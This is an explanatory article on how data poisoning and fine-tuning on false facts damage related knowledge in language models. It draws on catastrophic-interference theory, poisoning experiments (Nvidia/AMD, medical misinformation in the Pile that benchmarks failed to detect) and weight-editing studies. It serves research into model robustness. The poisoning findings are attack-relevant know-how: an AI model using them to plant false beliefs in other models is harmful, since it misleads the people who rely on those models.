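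According to the same summary, French later found that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large output error, the two quantities that the formula multiplies. The summary also describes work by Stephan Lewandowsky that challenges French's view that a network must lose some ability to generalize in order to forget less. In Lewandowsky's simulations, techniques such as sharpening reduced interference without harming generalization, although narrowing the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds did harm it. A network can benefit from separating items that need different answers while keeping the overlap between items that can share one.

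### Why intermediate similarity can be worst

Even if overlap causes forgetting, the most similar tasks do not always interfere most. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on one task and then on another. When the first task was to tell two animals apart or two objects apart, a similar second task caused less forgetting than a dissimilar one. But when the first task included two kinds of animal and two kinds of object, the networks lost more accuracy on the categories most like those in the second task.

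Their explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. Training on both animals and objects teaches a network to represent them differently. Training only on animals doesn't, so even a task about objects can overlap with what the network has already learned. In a further test, they added a category of miscellaneous images to the first task, to encourage the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and found that this could reduce the forgetting.

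Ramasesh and colleagues also analysed a simplified network in which only the last layer changes during the second task. The most an old output can change is then proportional to how much its features overlap with those of the new examples and to how large the errors on those examples are. Without overlap, the old output doesn't change. Even with overlap, it changes little if the second task is identical to the first, because the errors are already small. When the researchers blended images and labels from the two tasks in different proportions, forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends.

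A simple calculation shows how such a peak can arise. Let *s* be the overlap between two tasks, and suppose the disagreement between their answers is 1 − *s*, so that more similar inputs have more similar answers. The interference is then proportional to *s*(1 − *s*). The product is 0.16 when *s* is 0.2, rises to 0.25 when *s* is 0.5, and falls to 0.16 when *s* is 0.8.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found a peak in forgetting that has a different cause. They trained a "student" network with two hidden units to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, each with a single hidden unit. The student had a separate set of output weights for each teacher and enough capacity to learn both. They varied the cosine between the teachers' input weights from 0 to 1. The student forgot relatively little of the first teacher when these weights were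 perpendicular or identical, and most when they were moderately similar.

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) proposes that a student network forgets most when its second teacher is moderately similar to its first. In that case, adapting the old unit gives some immediate benefit, so training changes that unit and damages what it had learned. If the second teacher is very different, gradient descent tends to use the student's spare unit and leave the old one largely intact. If the teachers are identical, the old unit already has the right weights.

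The result also depends on when forgetting is measured. With identical input weights, Lee and colleagues' student network forgot quickly at first and then recovered. In much wider networks, forgetting peaked highest during training when the tasks were very similar but not identical, while forgetting at the end of training was worst at more moderate similarity. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that found forgetting increases with similarity in networks whose first-layer weights barely change. A short fine-tuning run may be closer to that case.

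These studies compare whole tasks, and their results don't carry over directly to a single false fact. Similar tasks often have the same answers, whereas poisoning teaches a wrong one. If a question has almost the same representation as the target but its right answer differs from the taught one, the similarity doesn't protect it. For neighbours that had the target's old answer, damage should therefore keep rising with overlap. Damage is more likely to peak at intermediate overlap if the closest neighbours share the taught answer, or if training changes the representations.

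Another experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues comes closer to collateral damage. They trained a network to recognize six broad categories, then changed the animals in two of them. Among the medium-sized mammals, for example, they replaced foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons. Of the four unchanged categories, performance fell most on large carnivores, the only animals among them. The other three were food containers, vehicles and electrical devices.

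### Six predictions for poisoned models

If catastrophic interference explains the collateral damage, experiments on poisoned language models should find the following:

1. Damage follows overlap. Among facts that the model knew equally well and whose answers conflict equally with the taught one, those with the greatest overlap with the target should flip most often. This should hold even if a person would see no connection between them. If facts at every level of overlap suffer equally, general degradation is a better description.

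2. Damage grows with the error that the training corrects, whether the new fact is true or false. This complicates the use of a matched truthful control. If the model already knows the true statements, they produce little error, so a control that does less harm doesn't prove that falsehood itself causes the damage.

3. Wrong answers move towards the taught answer. If the false year is 1990, other companies' founding years should shift towards 1990, especially those that the model previously gave as 1993. The probability of 1990 should rise even for facts that don't flip. Errors scattered over many unrelated years would count against simple overwriting, unless the poisoned facts taught many different answers.

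4. The model often relearns lost facts quickly. A small shift is enough to flip an answer, and much of the old association may survive underneath. Tests should therefore show savings, even if nobody corrects the poisoned fact. Longer training that rebuilds the representations could leave less to recover.

5. Interleaving protects old facts. Adding true statements about neighbouring facts to the poisoned data should reduce the damage, including damage to some neighbours that the added statements don't mention. Statements that overlap little with either the target or its neighbours should help much less. Ramasesh and colleagues found that replaying old examples worked mainly by limiting changes to the layers nearest the output.

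6. Prior training on related material protects old facts. The workshop summary reports that such training virtually eliminated interference in experiments by Phil Hetherington, because the networks gave new items representations that overlapped less. Repetition alone may not help. French noted that a network trained on an association 1,000 times forgot it as quickly as one trained 100 times. More pretraining can even make a model more fragile: Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after fine-tuning than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The prediction is therefore about how well earlier training separates related facts, and the amount of training is only a rough guide to that.

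## What damage to other facts has been measured in poisoned models?

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned language models on false facts about one topic and then counted how many more errors the models made on other topics. Errors increased more on related topics than on unrelated ones, as the theory of interference predicts. But the researchers didn't design the experiment to test that theory, and other explanations fit some of the results about as well.

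### Nvidia, AMD and pandas

The experiment used ten pairs of topics, each with a dominant topic and a long-tail topic from the same field, classified by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. One pair was Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor, a much less famous chip maker. In separate runs, the researchers falsified dates, places or names.

They applied LoRA to every attention and feed-forward matrix in the model. Attention layers let each position in a text draw on earlier positions, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. The training could therefore change nearly all of the model's machinery, not just one chosen layer. For each topic, they reported the rise in the error rate:

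Δ*E* = (wrong answers ÷ questions asked) − *E*_base

Here *E*_base is the error rate before the training. With 200 poisoned samples about Nvidia, the error rate rose by about 42 percentage points for Nvidia and about 15 for AMD. When the target was a long-tail topic, the error rate rose by about 65 points for that topic but by less than 7.5 for its neighbours.

The paper gives the other comparisons only as ratios. When the target was a dominant topic, the rise for related dominant topics was 320% higher than for unrelated topics and 71.8% higher than for related long-tail topics. If AMD's 15-point rise is typical of related dominant topics, the rise was about 3.6 points for unrelated topics (15 / 4.2) and about 8.7 points for related long-tail topics (15 / 1.718).

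| Topic tested | Rise in errors after poisoning a dominant topic | Rise in errors after poisoning a long-tail topic |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | about 42 points | about 65 points |
| Related dominant topic | about 15 points | under 7.5 points |
| Related long-tail topic | about 8.7 points (calculated) | under 7.5 points |
| Unrelated topic | about 3.6 points (calculated) | no figure given |

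The 320% is therefore a difference of about 11 points. That is still substantial, and it counts against general degradation as the whole explanation, because a model that had become worse at everything should have lost about as much on unrelated topics. The damage to neighbouring topics also wasn't proportional to the damage to the target. AMD's errors rose by about a third as much as Nvidia's, while errors on the neighbours of long-tail topics rose by less than an eighth as much as errors on the targets.

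Scores on standard tests barely changed. After 200 poisoned samples, the MMLU score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had fallen by 0.7 points, and its score on a mathematics test had risen slightly. However, the paper puts the target damage in the benchmark experiment at just over 23 points, so the model tested may have been less badly damaged than the one in the Nvidia example. MMLU is also too broad to show whether the neighbouring facts were damaged.

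### How many facts did the models lose?

Peng and colleagues report the rise in the error rate without the starting error rates, so it can't be converted into a flip rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about AMD correctly before the training and 65 afterwards. Its error rate has risen by 15 points, but it has lost at least 15 of the 80 facts it knew, which is a flip rate of about 19% or more. If it also corrected five of its earlier mistakes, it must have lost 20 facts, and the flip rate is 25%.

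The starting rates also matter for comparing topics. If the model knew less about Lattice than about AMD, it had fewer facts to lose, which could explain some of the difference between 8.7 and 15 points. This is a less convincing explanation for why poisoning long-tail targets did so little harm to their neighbours, since some of those neighbours were dominant topics too.

The paper's choice of unrelated topics, such as pandas, raises another problem. Nvidia and AMD both have founders, headquarters and a founding year, but pandas don't. A model trained to answer "1990" to questions about Nvidia's founding might start to give that answer for companies in any industry. This would harm answers about AMD more than answers about pandas, even if the model stored nothing in common about the two chip makers. A better comparison would ask the same questions about an equally famous company from another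 industry, such as an airline.

Lattice is a useful comparison because it is both a company and a chip maker. If only the type of question mattered, the damage to related long-tail topics should have been as large as the damage to related dominant ones, unless the model knew less about the long-tail topics to begin with. The paper reports how many answers were wrong but not what they were, so it can't show whether the model's answer for AMD's founding year moved towards the false year for Nvidia.

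### Smaller and compressed models

Peng and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2. With 200 poisoned samples, errors about the target rose more in the smaller models than in the larger ones, by a relative 37.2% for dominant topics and 63.6% for long-tail topics. In the benchmark experiment, damage to the target was just over 23 points for the smaller Llama and 17 points for the larger one.

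Compressed models were more vulnerable than the models they came from. Developers compress a model by removing some of its parts (pruning) or by training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). In the main comparison, between the 8-billion-parameter Minitron and its 15-billion-parameter original, errors rose 17.6% more in the compressed model for dominant topics and 25.5% more for long-tail ones. If the original's error rate rose by 40 points on a dominant topic, the compressed model's would rise by about 47. The researchers found the same tendency in three other pairs of models, including one in which they had cut layers 50 to 58 out of the larger Qwen2 model.

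All these figures concern the poisoned facts. They don't show whether a small model also loses more of the neighbouring facts.

They don't isolate the effect of size either. The LoRA matrices had a rank of 32 in both models, so the training adjusted about 1.6% as many numbers as there are in a square attention matrix of the smaller Llama, but only about 0.8% as many in the larger one. That difference may be why the larger model changed less. Its MMLU score still fell by 1.4 points after 200 samples, twice as much as the smaller model's, so the model that better resisted the false fact didn't keep its other knowledge better.

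### Spare copies and dense links

Peng and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is redundancy. A dominant fact appears many times in pretraining, so the model may store it in several groups of weights. If poisoning corrupts some of these, the others can still produce the right answer. A rare fact may have no such backup. This would explain why errors about the target rose by an average of 34.9 points across dominant topics and 53.6 across long-tail ones, and why models with fewer spare weights did worse.

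Redundancy is a good defence against losing weights at random, but gradient descent changes every weight that contributes to the error, including those in the spare copies, for as long as the error lasts. Spare copies might slow this down, but so might higher confidence. If a model is more confident about Nvidia's founding year than Lattice's, training has to change its output more before it prefers the false year for Nvidia, even if it stores each fact only once. Larger models may also be more confident about the facts they know. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare dominant and long-tail facts that the model held with equal confidence.

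The other explanation is association. Names such as Nvidia and AMD often occur in the same texts, so a model may store them in a dense cluster of linked concepts. Peng and colleagues compare such clusters to the stable states of a Hopfield network, a type of memory that can recover a whole stored pattern from part of it. The links would help the model retrieve a partly damaged fact, but they would also spread damage from one dominant topic to another. Long-tail topics would have few such links, so both effects would be weaker.

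Another experiment gives this idea some support. The researchers mixed false facts about a dominant topic with an equal share of false facts about a second topic. If false facts about the dominant topic alone raised errors by 40 points, the paper's ratios imply a rise of about 41 points when the second topic was unrelated, 45 when it was a related long-tail topic and 50 when it was a related dominant one. The one-matrix memory would behave this way if the related topics had overlapping keys, because each change would add to the other. The effect did not appear when the main target was a long-tail topic.

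However, the association hypothesis is compatible with many different results. Dense links are supposed to protect facts about Nvidia from false statements about Nvidia but expose them to false statements about AMD. Both effects are possible, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how strong either should be.

Poisoning dominant topics could also spread more damage without any difference in overlap. If the model assigns a very high probability to the true answer, training on a false one produces a larger error that persists for longer. The weights may then move further than they would for a long-tail fact that is quickly overwritten. This would still be interference, but the size of the error would explain the difference between dominant and long-tail targets.

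### A limited test of overlap

Most of the paper infers the mechanism from the pattern of errors, but an appendix to the published version also looks inside a model. Peng and colleagues placed the names of different topics among the same context words, such as "computing" and "AI", and ran them through the smaller Llama model. They then compared the attention matrices in its last layer, which record how strongly each position draws on the others. For two such matrices, *A* and *A*′, they defined the similarity as

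Sim(*A*, *A*′) = 1 − ‖*A* − *A*′‖ / (‖*A*‖ + ‖*A*′‖)

where ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical matrices have a similarity of 1. In eight of ten cases, a related dominant topic was more similar to the dominant topic than to the long-tail one. On average the similarity was 22.8% higher. That is suggestive, although ten tosses of a fair coin would produce eight or more heads about 5.5% of the time.

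To connect this result to the damage, the appendix uses the same update as the one-matrix memory and assumes that the keys for two dominant topics have a much larger dot product than the keys for a dominant topic and a long-tail one. A 22.8% difference in attention doesn't establish that, because the keys depend on what the model draws from each position as well as on how strongly it attends to that position. The shared context words also made the inputs more alike than ordinary texts about the two companies would be.

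The researchers also measured how far poisoning shifted a topic's internal representation in the second-to-last layer. Dominant topics such as Nvidia shifted 13.6% further when the researchers poisoned a related dominant topic, such as AMD, than when they poisoned a related long-tail topic or an unrelated one. Most of the shift therefore occurred regardless of which topic they poisoned. Long-tail topics shifted little in any condition.

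Both measurements compare one group of topics with another. Neither tests whether the model made the most errors after the training on the individual topics that had overlapped most with the target beforehand.

### Would true statements have done the same?

Peng and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the same models before any fine-tuning. They also trained some models on other kinds of false text, such as text with errors scattered over several positions. They never trained a model on the same passages with the true founding year, so they can't say how much of AMD's 15-point rise depends on the year being false.

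The unrelated topics are a partial substitute, because their rise of about 3.6 points gives a rough idea of how much harm fine-tuning does regardless of topic. But fine-tuning on true statements about Nvidia could also disturb what a model knows about AMD more than what it knows about pandas. In the classic experiments, training a network on true sums was enough to wipe out its knowledge of other sums.

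Fine-tuning a language model on true facts can also make it lose many facts it already knew. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model trained on correct identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological functions and processes. The model knew 43 of the identifiers before training and began to get 24 of them wrong during it. It was much more likely to lose identifiers missing from the training data than those included in it, and a term's popularity didn't predict whether the model would lose its identifier. These identifiers are arbitrary codes and may be easier to disrupt than a famous company's founding year. In *MedKIT* (2026), continued training on new medical knowledge did only slight damage to neighbouring facts.

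Other comparisons gave mixed results. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, the model trained on true capitals lost almost as much on MMLU as the one trained on false ones. But Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) found in *Layer of Truth* that training with false statements lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, far more than training without them. After long training, some of their poisoned models also repeated themselves in loops when asked to justify their answers, so the lower scores may partly reflect general degradation.

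### Poisoned medical models

Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation in the Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. According to TechSpot, they replaced either 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information on one of three topics. The resulting models produced more misinformation about that topic and more harmful content about other medical subjects. NYU Langone, where the research team works, says the most popular open-source benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models.

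TechSpot gives no figure for the harm on other medical subjects, so that harm can't be compared with the 15 points for AMD. It does report that at a much smaller dose, with misinformation making up only 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure means little without the error rate of a model trained on the original text, although NYU Langone describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

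The design also differs from poisoning by fine-tuning because The Pile is pretraining text, so a model is trained on the misinformation alongside the rest of the collection, not afterwards. Catastrophic interference in the strict sense is therefore a poor explanation of the harm Alber and colleagues found on other subjects. Shared weights could still spread the effects of false text during mixed training, or the models may have learned something more general from many false articles, such as a tendency to give dangerous advice. The study measured harmful content, which is broader than wrong answers to factual questions, and this measure can't distinguish between the two explanations.

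A different method, editing the model's weights directly, appeared to leave other medical knowledge intact. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that researchers inserted incorrect biomedical facts by changing just 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. This suggests that the spread of damage depends on how the false fact enters the model. But a score on other tasks, like an MMLU score, could stay the same even if a few closely related facts changed.

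### Do other studies agree?

None of these other studies repeats the Nvidia and AMD experiment, but some bear on its conclusions about popularity and model size. Zhang and colleagues agree that changes to popular facts generally spread more errors. They also found that the damage persisted further from the target in larger models. Peng and colleagues reported that larger models were more robust, but they measured damage to the target, so the two findings are compatible. A fact could be harder to change in a larger model, and changing it could still damage more of the related facts.

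Two results from Churina and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the redundancy hypothesis. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 items, varying the share of false statements. The models shifted further towards the false answer on concrete facts that occur often in ordinary text than on specialized ones. When at least 90% of the statements were false, models of every size preferred the false answer in over 55% of cases, and the rate was highest, at about 64%, in the largest model.

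The two experiments differ too much to settle the matter. Peng and colleagues matched each dominant topic with a long-tail topic from the same field, whereas the items in the other experiment differed in subject and type of answer as well as in how common they were. The other experiment's largest model was also about the size of the smallest models in Peng and colleagues' main size comparison. Redundancy might help only in larger models, or popularity might matter less than how confident a model is in a particular answer.

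## How do transformers store facts, and do the conditions for interference still hold?

The network that lost its addition facts in 1989 had a single hidden layer of 50 units. Today's language models are transformers, which pass text through dozens of much larger layers. But about two thirds of the weights in a typical transformer are in its feed-forward layers, and each of these is a fully connected network with one hidden layer, much like the 1989 network, so interference may carry over. Whether it does depends mainly on how much the representations of different facts overlap in these layers, which researchers have begun to measure.

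### From question to answer

Take the prompt "Nvidia was founded in". The model splits it into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Let's assume that "Nvidia" is a single token, so the prompt has four positions. At each position, every layer adds two further vectors to the one already there:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the vector after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is the contribution of attention and *m*ₗ is the contribution of the feed-forward layer. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the sum at the final token, "in", determines the probability of each next token, and the most probable one should be the start of "1993".

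Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "Nvidia" contains nothing about the later words "was founded in". Feed-forward layers can't move information between positions, but they can add information the model learned in training.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) propose in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that models recall a fact in two steps. When the model processes the last token of a name, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network add what the model has learned about the subject to that token's vector, and attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. If they are right, the vector at "Nvidia" may already contain the founding year, the founders and the headquarters before the network has processed the rest of the question.

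### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe a feed-forward layer as a large set of memory cells. With small constant terms left out, the layer computes

FF(*x*) = *f*(*xK*ᵀ)*V*

The layer takes the dot product of its input *x* with every row of the matrix *K*. Each row belongs to one cell and describes a pattern that activates it. The function *f* sets negative results to zero, and the output is the sum of the rows of *V*, each multiplied by the activity of its cell.

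Geva and colleagues studied what the cells respond to by sampling 160 of them from a 16-layer model with 4,096 cells per layer. For each cell, they gave an expert the 25 fragments of training text that activated it most. The experts found at least one recognizable pattern for every cell, and 3.6 on average. One cell responded to fragments that ended in a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and another to text about television shows. Cells in the lower layers mostly responded to superficial patterns, such as a particular last word, while cells in the upper layers more often responded to topics.

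A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from every individual cell's top prediction. A founding year therefore probably comes from the combined output of hundreds of cells rather than from a cell of its own. Those cells also contribute to other answers, so training that changes them can change those answers too.

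Meng and colleagues use "key" differently, and their usage is the one that matters for measuring overlap. They treat the activity of all the cells together as the key *k*. The matrix *V* turns this key into a value, so it acts as the one-matrix memory described earlier, but within a real language model.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for the places where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They repeated the noisy run, each time restoring one internal vector to its original value. If restoring a vector brings back "Seattle", that vector probably carries information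 the answer depends on.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

They then tested whether they could change a fact by rewriting one feed-forward matrix, *W*. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes this change:

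*W* ← *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

*k* is the subject's key, and the vector Λ is chosen so that the new matrix maps *k* to exactly the desired value. The change is an outer product, like a step of gradient descent, except for the factor *C*⁻¹. The matrix *C* records which directions are common among keys in ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller along those directions, to disturb other memories less.

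To measure the damage, Meng and colleagues built a set of false facts called CounterFact. Each comes with neighbouring subjects that share the target's old answer. If the target fact is that Paris is in France, for example, Marseille can serve as a neighbour. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of neighbours for which the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the false one taught for the target:

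| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J (6 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 40.4 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 70.3 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 75.4 | 78.9 |

Limiting the weight changes protected neighbouring facts, but the models then often failed to give the new answer when the question was reworded. ROME did well on both neighbouring facts and reworded questions.

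Ordinary fine-tuning on one false fact made GPT-J prefer the false answer for nearly 90% of the neighbours, which should be the most vulnerable according to the worked example because they share the target's old answer. Some of this may have been general degradation, since GPT-J's text also became far more repetitive. GPT-2 XL provides clearer evidence because its text remained almost as varied as before. In a separate test, the same kind of fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. General degradation does not easily explain this large difference between neighbours and unrelated facts. However, the experiment had no control trained on matching true statements.

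### Where a fact is found and where it can be changed

If the middle layers store facts, editing should work best in the layer where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. Tracing often pointed to layers well outside the range that editing methods usually change, yet ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer they tested except the last.

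The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects.

Tracing results can also depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 with one phrasing, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. Tracing and editing don't always point to different layers, though. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The layers that tracing picked out closely matched the best layers for editing in one model (a rank correlation of 0.98), but matched them only weakly in the other (0.33).

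The residual stream may help explain why a fact can be changed at so many layers. Every layer adds to the same sum, so a change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes without erasing the original memory. Interference therefore depends less on where a fact was originally stored than on which weights the training changes and which other facts depend on those weights.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared the effects of training different parts of a model. They fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts that it had known beforehand:

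| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, but without any new facts | – | 95.8% |

In an experiment where all the new facts were true, training only the feed-forward layers caused as much learning and as much forgetting as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers caused little of either.

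These results are compatible with attention being important for recall. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that attention in the earliest layers of Qwen-based models contributes more to recalling facts than feed-forward layers do. A component can be essential for recalling old facts even if fine-tuning doesn't readily store new ones there.

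### Why the overlap is small but seldom zero

A space with *d* dimensions can have at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions. If every fact needed its own perpendicular key, a memory with keys of 1,000 numbers could hold only 1,000 facts. Language models store far more than that, so they rely on superposition, in which features have directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular.

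Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) studied a memory made of a single *d* × *d* matrix in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. The matrix can hold *d* associations if the keys are perpendicular, but with random keys the number grows almost in proportion to *d*², the number of weights in the matrix. Recall stays correct as long as the small contributions from all the other associations don't add up to outweigh the correct one.

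The typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√*d*, which is 0.14 for the 50 dimensions of the 1989 hidden layer but only 0.016 for the 4,096 cells in a layer of the model that Geva and colleagues studied. In the one-matrix memory, training on one fact would then move an unrelated answer only 1.6% of the way towards the new one, so poisoning one fact should do little harm to unrelated facts. But small overlaps can add up. If 10,000 unrelated training facts all pushed towards the same wrong answer, with overlaps of this size and random sign, the typical combined shift would be about 1.6 times the full distance to that answer, more than three times what it takes to flip an answer in the worked example.

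Superposition normally works because most features are inactive most of the time. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) points out that two rare features are seldom active together. If each is active in 1% of inputs and they are independent, both are active in only 0.01%. This keeps features from interfering with each other while the model answers a question, but not during training. A weight change made while one feature is active remains afterwards and affects the other feature whenever it is next active. Two facts can therefore interfere even if they never appear in the same text.

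### How much the keys overlap in real models

The most direct measurements come from research on model editing. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared subjects' keys in feed-forward layers in the lower-middle part of the network. The average cosine between the keys of two different subjects was 0.04 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 0.11 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In the Qwen model, keys for the same subject in differently worded prompts had cosines of 0.88 to 0.92.

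Closely related subjects were much less separate, with a cosine of around 0.5 between "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16". After an edit taught the model that Elon Musk had released the iPhone 16, it also said he had released the iPhone 11. Two editing methods produced this error, one of which uses *C*⁻¹ to protect other knowledge.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured the overlap among 128 facts in 11 models. They used the quantity that determines how much a ROME edit to the key *k* affects the output for another key, *k*′:

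*p*(*k*, *k*′) = *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*′ / *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*

A value of 0 means that the edit doesn't change the other output, and a value of 1 means that it changes both equally. In every layer of every model, most values were close to 0, but a few pairs overlapped strongly. Within each family of models, overlap tended to be weaker in larger models. It was generally stronger in later layers.

Some of the strongest overlaps are between names with similar endings. In the first layer of four models, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. When Hu and colleagues changed Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model gave French for Bukovsky too. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues suggest that the facts in such pairs are closely related, but spelling may be a simpler explanation, because the key comes from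 the last token of the name, in a layer that mostly detects superficial patterns. Interference could therefore damage a fact because its subject's name is spelled like the target's, even if the two subjects have little to do with each other.

Hu and colleagues' values apply directly to ROME but not to ordinary fine-tuning, because gradient descent uses the raw key, without *C*⁻¹. Hu and colleagues found that raw keys in the last layer of two Llama models did not tend to be perpendicular. Liu and colleagues did find nearly perpendicular raw keys, but in much earlier layers. Fine-tuning can change both the earlier layers and the last one, so measurements from a single layer may seriously underestimate how much two facts interact.

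### Two facts about the same company

Attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones, so "Nvidia was founded in" and "Nvidia has its headquarters in" produce the same activity at the token "Nvidia". The founding year and the headquarters therefore have identical keys there. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls this a key collision and reports that it causes problems for editing methods that change several facts about one subject at once. If overlap between keys were all that mattered, teaching the model a false founding year should nearly always damage its knowledge of the headquarters too.

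In a deep network, however, the interaction through a layer also depends on δ, the signal that travels back from the output. Two questions with identical keys won't interfere through a layer if their signals are perpendicular. Liu and colleagues reported a related measure, the cosine between the gradients of two edits to the same subject, such as its founder and its location. The average cosines were only 0.04 to 0.08 in the Qwen model and 0.10 to 0.15 in the Llama model. The founding year and the headquarters can thus share a key and remain largely independent, because they use different parts of the value stored under it.

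By contrast, the founding years of Nvidia and AMD have different keys but the same kind of answer, so their signals may be similar. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) gives some evidence of this. It reports that facts of the form "The capital of X is Y" share a set of directions, and that edits to these facts interfere through those directions.

The keys may be more alike at the final word of a prompt than at the company's name. At the end of "Nvidia was founded in" and "AMD was founded in", the model has to produce a year, and the preceding words are nearly the same. Measurements taken at the company's name miss any overlap there. Meng and colleagues found that edits made at tokens after the subject's name either generalized poorly to other wordings or spread to other subjects. Fine-tuning doesn't avoid these positions, so it could change how the model answers questions about founding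 years in general.

### What has changed since 1989

Transformers differ from the early networks in several ways, and not all of them reduce interference:

| Difference | Likely effect on overlap |
|---|---|
| Sparser activity | Lowers it |
| Many layers | Unclear |
| Attention | Unclear; it can separate facts or bring them together |
| Superposition | Keeps it above zero, though small for most pairs |
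| Vast interleaved pretraining | Lowers it between facts the model must distinguish; raises it between similar things |

Sparse activity reduces the overlap between inputs. If two inputs each activate a random 10% of cells, only about a tenth of the cells one uses are also used by the other, compared with half if each activates 50%. Transformers develop some of the sparsity that French's sharpening technique imposed, even when nothing in their training requires it. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that cells in modern models are rarely at exactly zero, but that much of their activity is small enough to have little effect.

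A model with many layers has more places where training can separate two facts, but also more places where the facts can interact. The effects in different layers can reinforce or cancel one another. Representations of names that look alike may overlap in the lower layers, and representations of subjects with similar meanings may overlap in the higher layers.

Attention can bring in context that distinguishes two otherwise similar inputs, but it can also copy the same context into both, as when two questions share the words "was founded in". Attention weights can also store facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simple one-layer transformer can recall every fact in an artificial task using either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights as the memory.

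Pretraining resembles the interleaved training in the penguin simulation, on a much larger scale. The model trains repeatedly on facts that need different answers, which tends to separate their representations. It also learns similar representations for similar things, as the small network did for the robin and the canary. Facts about closely related things are therefore vulnerable to interference once fine-tuning begins and the interleaving stops.

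Hu and colleagues' measurements suggest that larger models separate facts better, but they don't necessarily forget less. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the evidence on size as mixed and cites a case in which longer training removed the advantage of larger networks.

### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent language models use a design called mixture of experts, which looks like a defence against interference. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router selects a few experts for each token. The rest contribute nothing to the output, so training on that token doesn't change their weights, at least in that layer.

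*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal vectors, so tokens with similar vectors tend to go to the same experts. If routing were random, two tokens that each use 8 of 64 experts would share only one on average. Splitting the model into experts therefore gives the most protection to facts that already had little overlap, and the least to facts with similar vectors.

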